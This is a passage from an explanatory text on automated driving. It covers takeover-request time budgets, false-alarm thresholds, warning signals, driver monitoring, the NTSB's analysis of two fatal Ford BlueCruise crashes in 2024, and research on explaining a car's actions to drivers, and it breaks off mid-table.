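Whether the car can do this depends on how it identifies the hazard. Maps don't show stationary vehicles, so the car can identify one only when it comes within sensor range. The last column below assumes that this happens at 200 metres, a round figure chosen for illustration.

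| Speed | Distance for 7 s | Distance for 10 s | Time budget from 200 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 117 m | 167 m | 12.0 s |
| 100 km/h | 194 m | 278 m | 7.2 s |
| 130 km/h | 253 m | 361 m | 5.5 s |

With that range, the car could give the driver 10 seconds only up to 72 km/h and 7 seconds only up to 103 km/h. A slow vehicle ahead leaves more time than a stopped one. If it is moving at 80 km/h and the car at 130 km/h, the gap closes at 50 km/h, so the car takes about 14 seconds to close 200 metres.

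The useful detection range is the distance at which the car can identify a hazard reliably enough to act. If the radar picks up a faint return at 300 metres but the car must travel another 100 metres before it can distinguish a stopped lorry from a bridge, the useful range is 200 metres. Rain, a bend or a tall vehicle in front shortens it further.

A driver with a 7-second time budget at 130 km/h must start braking hard within 4.7 seconds to stop in time. A gentle stop at 3 m/s² would have to start within one second, or within four seconds if the budget were 10 seconds. Drivers with short budgets brake hard partly because they don't have time to stop more gently.

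A designer can give the driver more time by using longer-range sensors or, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, by having cars warn one another by radio. Driving more slowly or braking during the request also helps. If the car starts braking at 2 m/s² as it issues the request, it covers 253 metres in 9.5 seconds instead of 7.

### Designing for slow drivers

A time budget that suits the average driver can be too short for many others, because takeover times have a long tail of slow responses. In Körber's experiment, which used a 7-second budget at 120 km/h, young drivers with no other task took an average of 3.52 seconds to take over in heavy traffic, with a standard deviation of 1.17 seconds. To stop by hard braking, a driver would have to start within 4.9 seconds, which leaves the average driver 1.4 seconds to spare.

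If individual response times follow a log-normal distribution, a common choice because it has a long tail on the slow side, about 12% of drivers would respond too late to stop, though some of them could still steer around the obstacle. About 1% would not have responded by the time the car reached it. The time budget would have to be about 9.2 seconds for 99% of drivers to respond in time to stop, and about 11.2 seconds, or 372 metres, for 99.9%.

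These percentages are rough, because a small experiment can't show how the slowest take-over times are distributed. Zhang and colleagues say their data cannot show what time budget is safe, since crashes may come from extremely slow drivers, such as those who have fallen asleep, whom an experiment would rarely include. They found that the mean and standard deviation of take-over times rise together (a correlation of 0.82), so a condition that slows the average driver, such as holding a tablet, probably delays the slowest drivers even more.

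No budget covers everyone. The designer has to choose what fraction of drivers the request should serve and provide a fallback for the rest.

### Adapting the budget to the driver

If a car could predict how long a driver needs to take over, it could alert slow drivers earlier without bothering fast ones. Liang and colleagues investigated this in a driving simulator at TU Delft in the Netherlands. Their 57 participants, aged 18 to 72, rode at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway until the car was 7 seconds from a crash site in its lane. Three beeps and the words "Please Take Over!" then signaled them to take control, change lanes and pass the crash.

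Each participant did this nine times, once for each combination of traffic density (0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre) and one of three versions of a memory task. In the task, they watched a blue box move around a screen and pressed a button when its position matched the one zero, one or two steps earlier, depending on the version. The order of the nine conditions varied between participants, and the request to take over came at a random moment 30 to 60 seconds into automated driving. Afterwards, participants rated their performance and the risk they felt, and said how much more or less time they would have liked.

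Nobody crashed. Denser traffic made every measure worse: participants braked harder, steered more sharply, came closer to a collision, felt less safe and were less satisfied. The harder memory tasks also reduced satisfaction, raised perceived risk and shortened the time to collision, but had no significant effect on braking, steering or whether drivers felt they had enough time. On the whole, participants wanted more than 7 seconds. A simple formula described their preferences:

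preferred time budget = 0.86 × median takeover time + 6.14 s.

Drivers who took 2 seconds to take over would thus prefer about 7.9 seconds, and drivers who took 5 seconds about 10.4.

Liang and colleagues found that performance was best with buffers of 5 to 6 seconds and suggest that this range may be optimal, but their experiment can't really show that. Every request came at 7 seconds, so drivers had a 5- or 6-second buffer only if they took over within one or two seconds. These drivers may have performed better because they were more skilled or had easier scenes. The experiment also couldn't test buffers of 8 or 10 seconds, which might be better still. In an earlier study that Liang and colleagues cite, Li and colleagues varied the buffer from 3 to 6 seconds, and participants liked 4 best.

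In this experiment, quicker takeovers went with gentler manoeuvres, the reverse of the pattern in the 51-study meta-analysis. This is probably because every driver had the same 7 seconds, so those who responded early had more time left, whereas across studies, quick responses tend to come from situations that gave drivers little time.

Liang and colleagues derived a rule for an adaptive time budget from drivers' stated preferences. The car predicts the takeover time, then adds 6.35 seconds if the prediction is 3 seconds or less and 5.30 seconds if it is longer. The average error against those preferences was 13% smaller than with a fixed 7-second budget.

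That is weak support for adapting the budget. The buffers came from the same drivers' preferences, and most of these drivers wanted more than 7 seconds, so a fixed budget of 8 or 9 seconds might have done as well. The rule also oddly gives a driver with a predicted takeover time of 3.0 seconds a total of 9.35 seconds, but a slightly slower driver, at 3.1 seconds, only 8.40. Nobody has driven with the adaptive budget, because it was calculated after the experiment.

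An adaptive time budget would also need a good prediction of the driver's state, and the car would have to detect the hazard early enough to choose how much time to give. If the sensors first detect an obstacle 5.5 seconds away, the car can't give the driver more time than that at its current speed. It may be more practical for the car to estimate how long this driver would need and slow down when its sensors can't provide that much time.

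### How sure the car should be before it asks

So far the hazard has been certain. In practice, the car must decide whether to ask the driver to take over before it knows whether it will fail, so a request may prove unnecessary. *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro, 2021) models this decision with Bayesian decision analysis. The car keeps updating its probabilities as new data arrive, then chooses the action with the best expected result. The model repeats four steps.

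1. **Forecast the road.** The car predicts conditions a short way ahead, for instance over ten half-second steps, and calculates the probability of leaving its operational design domain.
2. **Forecast the driver.** From signals such as blinking or head position, it estimates how likely the driver is to be distracted, now and over the same few seconds.
3. **Score the options.** It calculates the expected utility of automated driving and of manual driving, taking account of safety, comfort and travel time.
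4. **Act.** If the probability from the first step passes a critical threshold and manual driving scores higher, the car issues a takeover request. If automated driving scores higher, handing over would make things worse, so the car makes an emergency stop. A lower threshold triggers only a warning.

The fourth step is the most useful idea in the model. It justifies a takeover request only when the risk of failure is high and the driver is likely to do better than the car.

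Ríos Insua and colleagues tested the model on a simulated road with rocks and puddles, where a distracted driver needed three time steps to respond and an attentive one needed one. Every crash happened while a distracted driver had control. The researchers attribute these crashes to human error, but the simulated car detected nearby rocks perfectly, so its automation had little chance to cause a crash, and the controller had given the distracted drivers control. Making the controller slower to issue requests and quicker to take control back from a distracted driver reduced crashes and skids. All the probabilities and utilities were invented, so the simulation shows that the method can run but not how much safer it would make a real car.

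The model also takes its warning thresholds as given. A simpler version of the decision shows where a threshold could come from. Let p be the probability that the automation will fail, C_f the cost of a needless request and C_m the cost of a missed one. Assume for now that a driver who gets a request always copes. If the car asks, the expected cost is (1 − p)C_f, because the request is needless whenever the automation would have coped. If it stays silent, the expected cost is pC_m. Asking is better when

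pC_m > (1 − p)C_f, which means p > C_f/(C_f + C_m).

If failing to make a needed request is 1,000 times as bad as making a needless one, the threshold is a failure probability of 1/1,001, or about 0.001. About 999 in 1,000 requests issued right at this threshold are needless, though the share is lower at higher probabilities. If real failures came once every 10,000 km and the car issued every request at the threshold, the driver would get a needless one every 10 km, or every six minutes at 100 km/h.

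### What false alarms cost

The rule produces so many requests because C_f includes only the brief annoyance of a needless one. Drivers who get hundreds of needless requests may learn to respond slowly or not at all, and C_f should include that harm too.

Suppose each needless request makes the driver one percentage point less likely to respond to the next real one. The total harm of a needless request is then 1 for the annoyance plus 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 for the added risk, or 11. The threshold rises to 11/1,011, or about 0.011, eleven times as high. If the drop were ten percentage points, the harm would be 101 and the threshold about 0.09. These percentages are invented, and a designer would have to measure the real effect over months of ordinary driving. *Decision support issues in automated driving systems*, a survey of the field, makes the related point that drivers may lose trust in a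 system that neglects subjective and emotional factors.

Raising the threshold means fewer takeover requests, so drivers are less likely to stop responding to them, but more real failures then occur without a request. Only better prediction reduces both problems at once.

If the driver copes with a real failure only with probability s, a request prevents less harm, and the threshold for making one rises to C_f/(C_f + sC_m). With the original costs and s = 0.5, it doubles to about 0.002. This higher threshold applies only to requests. Because a drowsy driver is less likely to cope, the car should slow down or stop by itself at a lower probability of failure than it would with an alert driver.

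The simple rule also ignores the option of waiting. Suppose a car at 130 km/h detects something 361 metres ahead and estimates a 1% probability that it is a solid obstacle. This is ten times the original threshold, so under the rule the car should ask the driver to take over. Three seconds later, at 253 metres, the car can classify the object with certainty. If waiting makes the driver five percentage points more likely to fail, its expected loss is 0.01 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 0.5. Asking at once has an expected loss of 0.99, almost twice as much. Waiting is better here, but it would not be if the delay raised the driver's chance of failing by enough, which is likely if the driver is reading.

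### Sound, speech, light and vibration

A request that appears only on a screen is a poor choice, because a driver looking elsewhere may miss it. A meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over 1.41 seconds sooner with either sound or vibration than with a visual-only request, although few studies made the comparison. Sound reaches drivers wherever they are looking, and seat vibration works even if they are listening to something else.

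Yoon and colleagues compared signals directly and found smaller differences, as tabulated by Liang and colleagues. Participants watching a video took over 2.42 seconds after a visual request, 2.23 seconds after a sound and 2.18 seconds after a vibration. With light and vibration together they took 1.88 seconds, and adding sound did not reduce this further (1.95 seconds). Individual times had a standard deviation of about a second, so the choice among these signals matters less than differences between drivers. Using two channels is still sensible, because a driver may miss one of them.

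Zhang and colleagues found that ambient lights at the edge of the driver's view and signals showing where the hazard is had almost no effect on takeover time, though a directional signal might still improve what the driver does next. In the 51-study meta-analysis, head-up displays, which project information onto the windscreen, were associated with takeover times about 15% shorter.

Zhang and colleagues counted both speech and tones as sound, so whether speech works better than a tone remains open. A tone takes a fraction of a second, while a phrase such as "stopped vehicle ahead" takes a second or two but tells the driver what to look for. Whether giving a reason helps is a separate question. If the driver has 5 seconds to take over, the system should probably give a tone and a vibration first, and any words afterwards.

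Practice and free hands shorten takeover time more than the choice of signal does. Drivers take about one second longer on their first takeover than on their next, and holding a device adds 1.33 seconds, whereas changing from one effective signal to another saves a few tenths of a second. Zhang and colleagues advise training drivers instead of inventing new signals.

### One request or two

In a staged request, the system first notifies the driver that they will soon be needed, then instructs them to take over. The notice gives the driver time to put down a phone and look at the road. It should help, because drivers who could anticipate a request responded about half a second faster in the few studies that tested this.

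Liang and colleagues describe an experiment in which a 7-second interval between the stages gave drivers enough situation awareness, good performance and high satisfaction. With 9 seconds, drivers paid more attention to their other task. The experiment only compared intervals, so it doesn't show how much better two stages are than a single request issued at the same moment as the first notice.

Staging the request also makes false alarms less of a problem. A quiet notice disrupts the driver less than an order to take over, so under the threshold rule the car can issue it at a lower probability of failure and cancel it if the road proves clear. The two warning levels in the model by Ríos Insua and colleagues could work this way. The benefit lasts only as long as drivers keep responding to the notice, and they could learn to wait for the second stage if the car often cancels the first.

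A two-stage request with a 7-second interval followed by a 7-second budget takes 14 seconds, or about 506 metres at 130 km/h. That much warning is easy to give before an exit or roadworks marked on the map. If the car first recognises a stopped vehicle at 200 metres, there is time for one request at most.

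## Checking that the driver is able to respond

A takeover request helps only if the driver can act on it. In a silent failure the car issues no request, so the outcome depends heavily on whether the driver was already watching the road. A driver monitoring system uses cameras and sensors to estimate whether the driver is watching and able to respond. At Level 2 it has to keep the driver watching the road, while at Level 3, where the driver may look away, it has to check that the driver could take over in time.

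### What the sensors measure

The simplest method is to check whether the driver's hands are on the wheel. A sensor in the steering system measures the small turning force, or torque, that a hand applies to the wheel, and the car warns the driver when the sensor detects none for some time. A hand on the wheel is weak evidence of attention, and a driver can produce a similar torque by hanging a weight on the rim.

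A camera facing the driver gives more direct evidence. Software finds the eyes and other features in each image, works out which way the head and eyes are pointing, and assigns the gaze to a zone such as the windscreen or the central screen. Drooping eyelids suggest drowsiness, but the software has to follow them over time, because a blink and the start of sleep can look the same in a single image. Posture and full hands matter most at Level 3, because a driver who has reclined the seat or is holding a tablet may be slow to take over even when looking up.

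Ford, for example, combines such measurements in the 2022 Mustang Mach-E. Two of these cars, both running BlueCruise, hit stationary vehicles in early 2024, killing three people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents but can't regulate carmakers, describes the cars and the crashes in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

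BlueCruise has two modes. The hands-required mode works on most roads with clear lane markings and monitors both steering torque and gaze. The hands-free mode works only on certain mapped motorways and monitors gaze alone, through a camera on top of the steering column. The system counts drivers as attentive only when their gaze falls on the windscreen.

The camera system does not check for drowsiness or drunkenness. Ford has a separate feature that infers drowsiness from variations in the driver's steering, but it works only while the driver steers by hand. It cannot help while the automation is steering, when the driver has less to do and is more likely to doze.

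### From a glance to a warning

BlueCruise gives its first warning when the driver has looked away from the road continuously for 5 seconds. At 120 km/h, the car travels 167 metres in that time. The warning is usually a message on the instrument panel with a chime, but if the driver is already looking at the panel, the chime follows the message 3 seconds later. If the driver still doesn't look up, the car gives a continuous sound and a signal the driver can feel, and then brakes.

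The timer's weakness is that a single forward look of 0.2 seconds resets it. A driver could spend the whole journey looking at a screen for 4.8 seconds, then at the road for 0.2 seconds, and never get a warning, despite watching the road only 4% of the time.

### Eyes on the road and attention to the road

People can take in a road scene quickly if they expect trouble. In a laboratory study that the NTSB cites, half of the video clips contained a hazard. Younger viewers reached 80% accuracy with clips of about a quarter of a second, and older viewers with clips of a little under half a second. In a second study, by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, hazards were rare, as they are on a quiet motorway. Only 1% of the scenes contained one, and viewers missed 57% of the hazards, although these were sudden and obvious.

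Looking away also slows drivers' responses after their eyes return to the road. Horrey and Wickens had people drive a simulator by hand and made hazards appear about 2.5 seconds from a collision, just as the drivers looked back at the road. Drivers took 2 seconds on average to respond after looking at a display in the car for more than 1.6 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds after glances shorter than 1.1 seconds. They crashed more often after the longer glances and did not crash after the shorter ones.

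A driver who looks at a hazard for a long time may still not be ready to respond to it. The NTSB cites research by Victor and colleagues in which drivers saw the hazard coming but expected the car to deal with it. A camera can detect that a driver isn't watching, but not whether a driver who is watching understands what the car is about to do. Of Endsley's three levels, it gives some evidence about perception and almost none about comprehension or projection.

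### The crash in San Antonio

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E with BlueCruise in hands-free mode was travelling in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, at 74.7 mph (120 km/h), about 5 mph over the speed limit. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the same lane. Its driver had about four times the legal alcohol limit, though investigators could not establish why he had stopped. The Ford hit the Honda without braking or steering, and the Honda's driver died.

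The road was straight, dry and lit, and the Honda was in view for about 400 metres, or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. Some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. The driver of a Chevrolet ahead of the Ford saw the Honda late but changed lanes in time. The Ford's driver, who was following directions to a charging station on the central screen, told the police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

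The car had twice warned the driver to look at the road, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact. The monitoring system recorded where he looked during the last 5 seconds. The distances below assume a constant speed.

| Seconds before impact | Where the driver looked | Distance to the Honda at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Central screen | 167 m |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 120 m |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Central screen | 107 m |
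| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 53 m |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Central screen | 40 m |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 7 m |

The driver looked at the road for 1 second out of 5. (An earlier passage of the report puts the total at 0.4 seconds, but the itemised glances add up to 1.) Even with hard braking at 8 m/s², he had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact to stop in time, so only the first of his three looks at the road could have prevented the crash. Throughout, the system classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence, because no single look away came near the 5-second limit.

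Euro NCAP, the European body that rates cars for safety, expects a car to warn the driver after 10 seconds of looking away within any 30, and the count resets only when the driver looks ahead for 2 seconds. It isn't clear that this rule would have saved the Honda's driver. Suppose each of the Ford's two warnings followed 5 seconds of looking away. If the Ford's driver never looked at the road for 2 full seconds between them, the rule would have required a warning just when the Ford gave its second one. If he did look for that long, the count would have restarted and might not have reached 10 before the impact.

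The second warning came early enough, since it left him almost 6 seconds to notice the Honda and start braking. It failed because the car stopped warning him after he looked briefly at the road. A better system would have kept warning him until he had watched the road long enough to see what was on it, or slowed the car while he wasn't watching.

### The crash in Philadelphia

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, another Mach-E, also in hands-free mode, was travelling at about 72 mph (116 km/h) through a work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, where the limit was 45 mph (72 km/h). A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Mach-E hit the Elantra without braking and pushed it into the Prius. The drivers of the Elantra and the Prius, one standing beside the cars and the other getting out, both died.

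Investigators estimated from a hospital test that the Ford's 23-year-old driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL at the time of the crash, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. A later test also found cannabis. Twenty-six seconds before impact, the car warned her to look at the road. For the last 5 seconds, the monitoring system recorded her gaze on the windscreen and classified her as attentive with high confidence.

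The camera's only stored image, taken 2 seconds before impact, shows her upright with both eyes open. Her left hand holds a dark, straight-edged object at the top of the steering wheel, with her thumb wrapped around it. Investigators sat a volunteer in the same posture in another Mach-E and had him look at a phone held in that position. The system recorded his gaze as on the windscreen every time, whether he held the phone upright or sideways. The camera faces the driver from the steering column, so an object between the top of the wheel and the glass is outside its view.

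The NTSB (2026) said in a press release that the monitoring system failed to distinguish looking at the road from looking at objects such as phones. The test supports this, but the driver's phone use is an inference. Her phone records show no call or text at the time of the crash, and investigators never got access to the phone, so they concluded in the full report only that phone use was likely.

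A driver could see the Elantra from about 160 metres if nothing was in the way. At her speed, this left about 3 seconds to start braking hard, whereas the speed limit would have allowed nearly 7. A car ahead of her had just swerved around the stopped vehicles. It may have blocked her view of them until she was closer, but its swerve was also a clue that something was wrong.

### Why the car did not brake

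In both crashes, the driver was the only safeguard likely to work, and neither driver is likely to have known this. Ford designed the adaptive cruise control so that, above 65 mph (105 km/h), it does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford told the NTSB that at long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped vehicle, and that braking suddenly for no reason endangers the traffic behind. The owner's manual does not mention this limit.

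Automatic emergency braking is a separate system with no such cut-off, but Ford said it would not expect the current generation to recognise a stationary vehicle at motorway speed at night. In the Philadelphia crash, the combined radar and camera data first showed a stationary vehicle ahead 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0 on a scale of 0 to 5, and emergency braking requires a 5. The car requested a collision warning only in the last 0.2 seconds.

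The cars therefore allowed hands-free driving at speeds where they would usually not respond to a stopped vehicle, and their monitoring system could classify drivers as attentive when they had barely looked at the road. A designer who knows of such a gap in the automation should set the monitoring thresholds to match it. A 5-second look away is tolerable only if the car can handle whatever may appear in that time.

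### Probable causes and recommendations

The NTSB attributed the San Antonio crash to the driver relying too much on the automation and becoming distracted, probably by the navigation screen. The car's inability to detect the Honda and the Honda's position in the lane contributed. The driver had owned the car from new and had driven it nearly 12,000 miles, so inexperience was not a factor. In Philadelphia, the probable cause was alcohol, perhaps made worse by cannabis, together with distraction, probably by the phone, that also stemmed from overreliance. The driver's speed contributed, as did Ford's failure to tie BlueCruise to the car's speed-limiting feature, which drivers could leave off or set to allow 20 mph over the limit.

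The NTSB (2026) sent its recommendations to Ford and two government bodies in letters dated 14 April 2026 and asked for replies within 90 days.

- **Ford** should make the monitoring in its new cars add up short glances, tell a look at the road from a look at a phone in front of it, and time its warnings to keep the eyes off the road as briefly as possible. BlueCruise should not run with emergency braking switched off, and should allow less speeding.
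- **NHTSA** should require the same standard of monitoring in every new car with a Level 2 system. It should also require such cars to record what the automation and its warnings were doing before a crash, and to notify the manufacturer of serious crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum.
- **The Department of Transportation** should write guidelines for Level 2 systems, including maximum speeds that reflect what the whole system can handle.

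The NTSB also repeated an older request that all new cars detect alcohol impairment and prevent or limit driving. Such a system might have helped more in Philadelphia than any improvement in gaze tracking. In 2021 Congress ordered a rule on impaired-driving technology by November 2024. NHTSA missed that deadline and expected that by November 2026 it would only have finished analysing public comments.

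Better monitoring would probably have helped in San Antonio, where the car's data contained evidence that the driver was distracted but the software discarded it. It is less clear that it would have helped in Philadelphia, where the driver was drunk. A system that detected the phone would have warned the driver, who might have put it down and still not reacted within 3 seconds.

### Predicting readiness from awareness and spare capacity

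A gaze timer can tell the car that a driver has looked away, but what a takeover system needs is a forecast of how well this driver would cope if asked now. Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, compared two things that might provide one. The first is situation awareness. The second is spare capacity, which they define as

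spare capacity = task capability − task demand,

or how much more the driver could handle than the situation requires. A skilled driver on an empty road has plenty. The same driver in dense traffic, with a memory task still in mind, may have almost none, even with a good picture of the road.

The experiment was evidently the TU Delft one described earlier, in which each driver took over nine times to pass a crash site. Of the 513 takeovers, 466 were usable. After each takeover, drivers rated their understanding of the situation, their alertness before the request, their capability and the demands of the task. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where they looked from 30 seconds before the request until they had changed lanes.

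The researchers then trained a machine-learning model (XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees) to predict reaction times, the quality of the manoeuvre and the drivers' own ratings of it. The baseline model used only the driver's characteristics, such as age, experience and driving style. They tested whether adding the driver's awareness or spare capacity improved the predictions.

Drivers with higher situation awareness responded faster, especially in their first, reflexive movements. Spare capacity mattered more for the quality of the response, and drivers with more of it generally drove a better path around the crash site and were more satisfied with how it went. If this holds on real roads, checking only whether the driver is looking ahead may predict who will grab the wheel quickly but not who will then drive well. The findings also suggest that the car could help by reducing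 the demand on the driver, for example by pausing a video or slowing down, as well as by redirecting the driver's eyes.

A carmaker could not simply install this model, because a car has to make its forecast before the takeover request, from sensors alone. Many of the model's inputs are questionnaire answers that drivers gave after the takeover. By then they knew how it had gone, and someone who had just swerved badly may have rated their capability low for that reason. This would make spare capacity look like a better predictor than it is. The experiment also admitted only people who could drive without glasses, whereas the driver in San Antonio wore them.

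Whether the model was trained on data from the same driver also matters a great deal. With nine takeovers per person, a random split that keeps a fifth of the takeovers for testing has about a one in two million chance of putting all nine of a given driver's takeovers in the test set. Nearly every driver in the test set is therefore also in the training data, and the model can score well by having learned that a particular person is slow. In a new car, the model has no data on the buyer or on anyone who borrows or rents the car. Designers should therefore ask for results from a test that holds back whole drivers, which will usually be worse. The car can then improve on those results by learning how its regular driver behaves, but real takeovers are so rare that it would have few examples.

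### What the rules require

UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers Level 2 systems in the countries that apply it. It requires the car to monitor whether the driver is engaged, give increasingly urgent warnings if not, and act by itself if the warnings fail. The European Union also requires systems that track the driver's gaze and warn of distraction, whether or not the automation is on. This requirement has applied to new models since 2024 and to all new cars since July 2026.

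The United States has no equivalent. The NTSB asked for performance standards for driver monitoring in 2020. NHTSA has since done research and presented first results in November 2025, but it had not proposed a standard by the time of the BlueCruise report.

### False alarms, annoyance and privacy

Stricter monitoring will sometimes warn drivers who are paying attention. Suppose a system judges the driver once a minute, and the driver is distracted in 5% of those minutes. The system catches 90% of the distracted minutes but also flags 2% of the attentive ones. In 1,000 minutes it gives 45 correct warnings and 19 false ones, so about 30% of its warnings are false. If it flagged 10% of the attentive minutes, about two-thirds of its warnings would be false. A false warning on the instrument panel also does some harm itself, because it leads a driver who was watching the road to look down and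 read it.

A stricter rule need not produce many more false warnings if it measures the total time a driver spends looking away. A driver who spends 1 second in every 5 checking the mirrors and speedometer looks away for 6 seconds in 30, which is under Euro NCAP's limit of 10. The San Antonio driver's final pattern, kept up for 30 seconds, would total 24 seconds. Adding up the time easily distinguishes these two drivers, but a timer that resets after 0.2 seconds does not.

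Annoyance is a more serious objection, because annoyed drivers look for ways around the system. In one study of everyday driving that the NTSB cites, drivers of cars that required hands on the wheel got a hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at motorway speed. Some drivers will respond by switching the automation off, which may not matter much for safety. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared Nissan and BMW cars that had Level 2 systems with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features, and found no lower crash rate with Level 2. A driver who stops using BlueCruise but keeps emergency braking loses a convenience. Carmakers still have a reason to keep the warnings mild, because automation that drivers switch off is no longer a selling point.

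Driver monitoring raises a privacy objection because a camera points at the driver's face for the whole journey. The car can warn the driver without storing or sending anything, since the software can analyse each image and delete it. The Mach-E's monitoring module kept 6 seconds of data and one photograph, and only after a crash, hard braking or emergency braking with BlueCruise on. Ford also collected data remotely from some cars, including when the driver looked away and the car's speed. Owners had to agree to share data when they first activated BlueCruise, but they could later withdraw their consent and keep using the system. Their consent covered anyone who borrowed the car.

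Stored images can, however, help crash investigators. Without the stored photograph, nobody would have known about the object in the Philadelphia driver's hand. The NTSB's proposed recording rule would cover the system's status, warnings and faults, but it does not list images of the driver. That would protect privacy better than Ford's practice, but in a case like Philadelphia, investigators would have only a record indicating that the driver was attentive.

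## Explaining the car's behaviour and checking that the explanation is true

A driver can watch the road attentively and still misjudge what the car is about to do. Designers try to prevent this by explaining the car's behaviour. The explanations help only if they are true and the driver has time to use them, and checking that they are true is harder than it seems.

### What to tell the driver, and when

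An explanation can describe what the car is doing ("Car is braking"), give the reason ("Obstacle ahead") or instruct the driver ("Brake"). The car needs only a record of its commands to describe its action, which the driver can often feel anyway. It must identify the cause correctly to give a reason. An instruction also requires it to work out which response is safe, which can depend on whether a lorry is alongside, for instance. A car with reliable enough information to tell the driver to brake could usually brake by itself, so specific instructions matter most when a fault prevents the car from acting.

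The time available limits how long an explanation can be. If the map shows roadworks two kilometres ahead, there is time for whole sentences, but once an obstacle is in view there is time for only a few words. After the event, the explanation can be as long as the driver will tolerate, and it can correct a false impression. For example, a driver whose car brakes for a shadow may otherwise think there was a real hazard.

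Drivers need some explanations before the journey. The drivers in San Antonio and Philadelphia most needed to know about the 105 km/h cut-off in Ford's cruise control before they set out, because neither car detected the failure in time to explain it.

People can learn from explanations when they are not under pressure. In *Effects of multimodal explanations for autonomous driving on driving performance* (Kaufman, Costa and Kimani, 2024), 41 novices picked up performance driving skills by watching an AI coach that explained, by voice or visually, what it was doing or why. Supervising automation is a different task, but the result contrasts with a takeover study by Boelhouwer and colleagues, in which giving drivers information from the system's manual during the takeover did not help.

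### One takeover request in five versions

Suppose a car at 120 km/h recognises a stopped van 7 seconds ahead. To stop in time, the driver must start braking hard within 4.9 seconds. The table is based on speech at 150 words a minute and a driver who waits for the message to end before braking.

| Request | What it contains | Length | Time left to start braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three short beeps | An alarm | 1.0 s | 3.9 s |
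| "Take over." | An instruction | 0.8 s | 4.1 s |
| "Brake. Stopped van." | An instruction and a reason | 1.2 s | 3.7 s |
| "Automation ending. Take over. Stopped van ahead." | The car's action, an instruction and a reason | 2.8 s | 2.1 s |
| "Please take over and brake, because there is a stopped van in your lane and a lorry on your left." | An instruction and a full account of the scene | 8.0 s | None; the car hits the van after 7 s |

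Drivers can start to respond before a message ends, so word order matters. The last version doesn't mention the van until more than four seconds into the message. The third takes barely longer than the beeps and includes the most useful fact. If the car's confidence is lower, "Take over. Obstacle" is safer because it doesn't commit the driver to braking. The request in the TU Delft experiments gave no reason.

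### The experiment with "how" and "why" messages

The best-known experiment on wording tested automatic braking, not takeover requests. In *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014), 64 students drove a 12-kilometre course in a simulator. They drove the car themselves, but it braked automatically for sudden hazards such as debris or a jaywalker. About a second before it braked, one group heard "Car is braking" (a "how" message), another heard "Obstacle ahead" (a "why" message), a third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", and a fourth heard nothing.

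Koo and colleagues recorded collisions, speeding, missed stop signs, traffic-light violations, driving time and how often the car ran over the edge of the road. Only the last differed significantly between groups. Drivers who heard "Car is braking" ran over the edge 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard the combined message. Koo and colleagues suggest that the "how" message made drivers passive, as if the car had taken responsibility for more than the braking.

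Later papers, among them *Information vs situation*, repeat the abstract's claim that "why" messages led to better driving. The results support this only in comparison with "Car is braking" alone. "Obstacle ahead" alone made no difference compared with silence. One significant result among six measures is also weak evidence. If the messages had no effect and the measures were independent, testing each measure for two separate effects and a combined effect would still produce at least one result significant at the 1% level about one time in six.

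Koo and colleagues also report that the combined message made drivers more anxious, although it was associated with the safest driving. The finding about anxiety is hard to assess because the paper defines higher scores as better feelings but gives the highest score to the group it describes as least positive. The experiment gives designers a reason to test whether the message "Car is braking" makes drivers passive, but it does not establish that explaining why the car acts prevents crashes.

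### Effects on trust and on driving

Much of the later research measures trust, which is easier than collecting evidence about rare crashes. In DBusiness' *Trust in autonomous cars increases when vehicles explain actions before executing*, Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan said that explanations promote trust only if they come before the car acts. *Development and evaluation of passenger assistance system concepts to reduce passenger discomfort* describes an experiment in which participants trusted an automated taxi more when it displayed its intended path, traffic controls or other road users.

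Other results are less favourable. In the simulator study in *Information vs situation*, drivers rated the car as trustworthy and safe regardless of how much feedback it gave. According to *From Black Box to Transparency*, short, task-relevant explanations tend to raise trust, while complex or inconsistent ones may reduce it. *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* reports that earlier findings on how reliability and transparency interact are mixed.

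Comfort and trust are reasonable goals for a taxi passenger, who has no driving to do. For a Level 2 driver, higher trust can turn into overreliance, so a better goal is for drivers to trust the car only where it performs well.

The design that increases drivers' trust most may not be the one that most improves their awareness. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested continuous windscreen displays with 48 drivers in a simulator. Showing what the car had detected improved situation awareness most, while showing what it planned to do increased trust most. A manufacturer that chose between the two using trust ratings would pick the one that did less for situation awareness.

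Wang and colleagues also cite several user studies in which explanations improved trust, awareness and the quality of takeovers, particularly when given with a takeover request. These studies are more relevant to a handover than Koo's experiment, but they mostly assume that the car has perceived the road correctly, and that assumption fails when a driver most needs help.

### When drivers accept or override a suggestion

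A car can also suggest an action and leave the decision to the driver. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, modelled how drivers respond. They first asked 315 people to rate, from −10 to 10, what they would gain or lose by following or ignoring a correct suggestion. The average ratings for possible cross-traffic at a junction were:

| Driver's decision | Car correctly suggests avoiding | Car correctly suggests not avoiding |
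|---|---|---|
| Avoid | 5.57 | 0.25 |
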